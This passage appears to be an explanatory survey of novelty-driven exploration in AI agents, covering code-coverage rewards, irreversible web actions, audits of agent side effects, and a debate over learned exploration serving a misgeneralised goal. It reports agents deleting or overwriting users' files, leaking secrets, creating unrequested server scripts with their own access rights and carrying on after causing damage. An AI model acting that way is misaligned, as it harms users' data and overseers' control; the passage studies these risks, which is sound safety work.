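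The agent got stuck clicking on the first news item or opening video sites, a new form of the noisy TV problem. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, avoided this by recording which parts of a web application's code had run. A step counts as new only if it runs code that no earlier step in the session has run, so a changing news feed earns nothing if the same code displays every item. They used this signal to select examples of good exploration and trained a model to imitate them. In ten unfamiliar applications, the model made an average of 20.7 new steps out of 50, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two other openly available agents. They did not train a version without the novelty signal, so the comparison does not isolate the signal's effect.

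### Actions that cannot be undone

A strange attempt at a mathematics problem only wastes some computation, but an agent on a website can place an order or delete an account. Niu and colleagues reward screen changes without distinguishing between opening a page and deleting one. Their trained agent described one click on a shopping page as a step towards adding a pair of jeans to the cart. Restarting the desktop after each episode would not cancel an order. Tian and colleagues' method counts the code behind a delete button as new until the agent runs it, so the agent earns a reward the first time it presses the button.

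No published study appears to have measured whether a novelty bonus makes a language model do more damage. Researchers have measured the side effects of agents carrying out ordinary tasks. Those measurements give some idea of how much harm an exploratory action can do, but not of how often a bonus would lead to such an action.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an audit of every request to change data in 5,825 runs on business software. Automatic checks confirmed that the requested result existed, but not that everything else had stayed the same, so an agent that also created a duplicate record still passed. In 12 tasks, one agent's most frequent change was to create a script that could run any code on the server with the agent's own access rights. If designers used such a check as the training reward, the agent would receive no penalty for unrequested changes.

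*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Of these reports, 44% involved writing to files, for instance replacing real content with generated data, while 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often agents cause damage.

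One precaution is to separate reversible actions from the rest. *WebOperator* (2025), a search method for agents that use websites, treats scrolling and opening menus as safe, and submitting a form as destructive because it changes stored data. It explores mostly with safe actions. But an action that only reads information can also do harm. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) that an agent searching through files triggered a fault that crashed the operating system's kernel. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in an environment where reading something can permanently prevent them from making a change they need to make later.

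*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, therefore recommends training web agents on a copy of the site or with simulated services instead of on live systems, because exploration includes actions that nobody anticipated and training may repeat them thousands of times. After release, it recommends limiting what the agent can access and requiring human confirmation of risky actions. A sandbox limits the damage but does not prevent all of it. The kernel crash happened inside DeepSeek's training sandboxes, where a fault can also disrupt other tasks on the same machines.

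### Who decides what to explore

These precautions protect the surroundings during training, but a model may also learn to explore and keep doing so after release. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that learned exploration raises a different safety problem from random exploration. Under the ε-greedy rule, designers can consider the policy and the random exploration separately. If the policy is safe without exploration, they only need to check that occasional random actions are safe on average in that environment, which Hubinger called a standard engineering question. When training uses an entropy bonus or RND, designers can't separate the two, because a single learned policy both explores and pursues the task. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that coherent exploration could do more harm than random actions, but Hubinger was also concerned about the purpose of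 the exploration.

On this view, a capable model explores because information helps it achieve the goal it has already learned. It has no incentive to check whether its designers intended that goal. Suppose designers train a model to reach the exit of a maze, where there is always a green arrow, and the model learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, better exploration helps the model find the arrow, which makes it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. It does not lead the model to try both the arrow and the exit to find out which one people want.

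A commenter replied that Hubinger had combined two kinds of exploration. In the first, an algorithm written by people collects experience from many parts of the environment across training episodes to find out where the reward is. The commenter put ε-greedy, entropy bonuses and RND in this group, and pointed out that the algorithm, not the model, determines where to explore. In the second, the policy itself may gather information about its situation within a single episode. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game *Dota 2*, learned to check how much health a powerful monster had left, because this varied between training games. Only this second kind could serve a goal that the model had learned. The commenter also objected that "safe exploration" normally means avoiding accidents, which ε-greedy exploration can cause too, and that whether a model explores in order to deceive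 or harm people is a nearly unrelated problem.

Hubinger accepted the distinction but replied that it becomes less clear when a model keeps learning after release, because the same behaviour then serves both the current task and later training. Hubinger still held that random exploration is easier to make safe on average, and later added to the original post that it was somewhat confusing.

The bonus for rare answers fits the commenter's first category, because the training program keeps the counts and the model never sees them. The penalty for repeated observations fits it less well. People wrote the rule, but it teaches the model to look for new observations within an episode, and the model kept doing so in unfamiliar rooms during tests. The model of Tian and colleagues also kept finding new code in unfamiliar applications without further training. Removing a novelty reward at release therefore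 may not stop the exploration it taught. This supports Hubinger's point that exploration can become part of the learned policy, but none of these experiments tested whether a model explores to serve a goal its designers did not intend.
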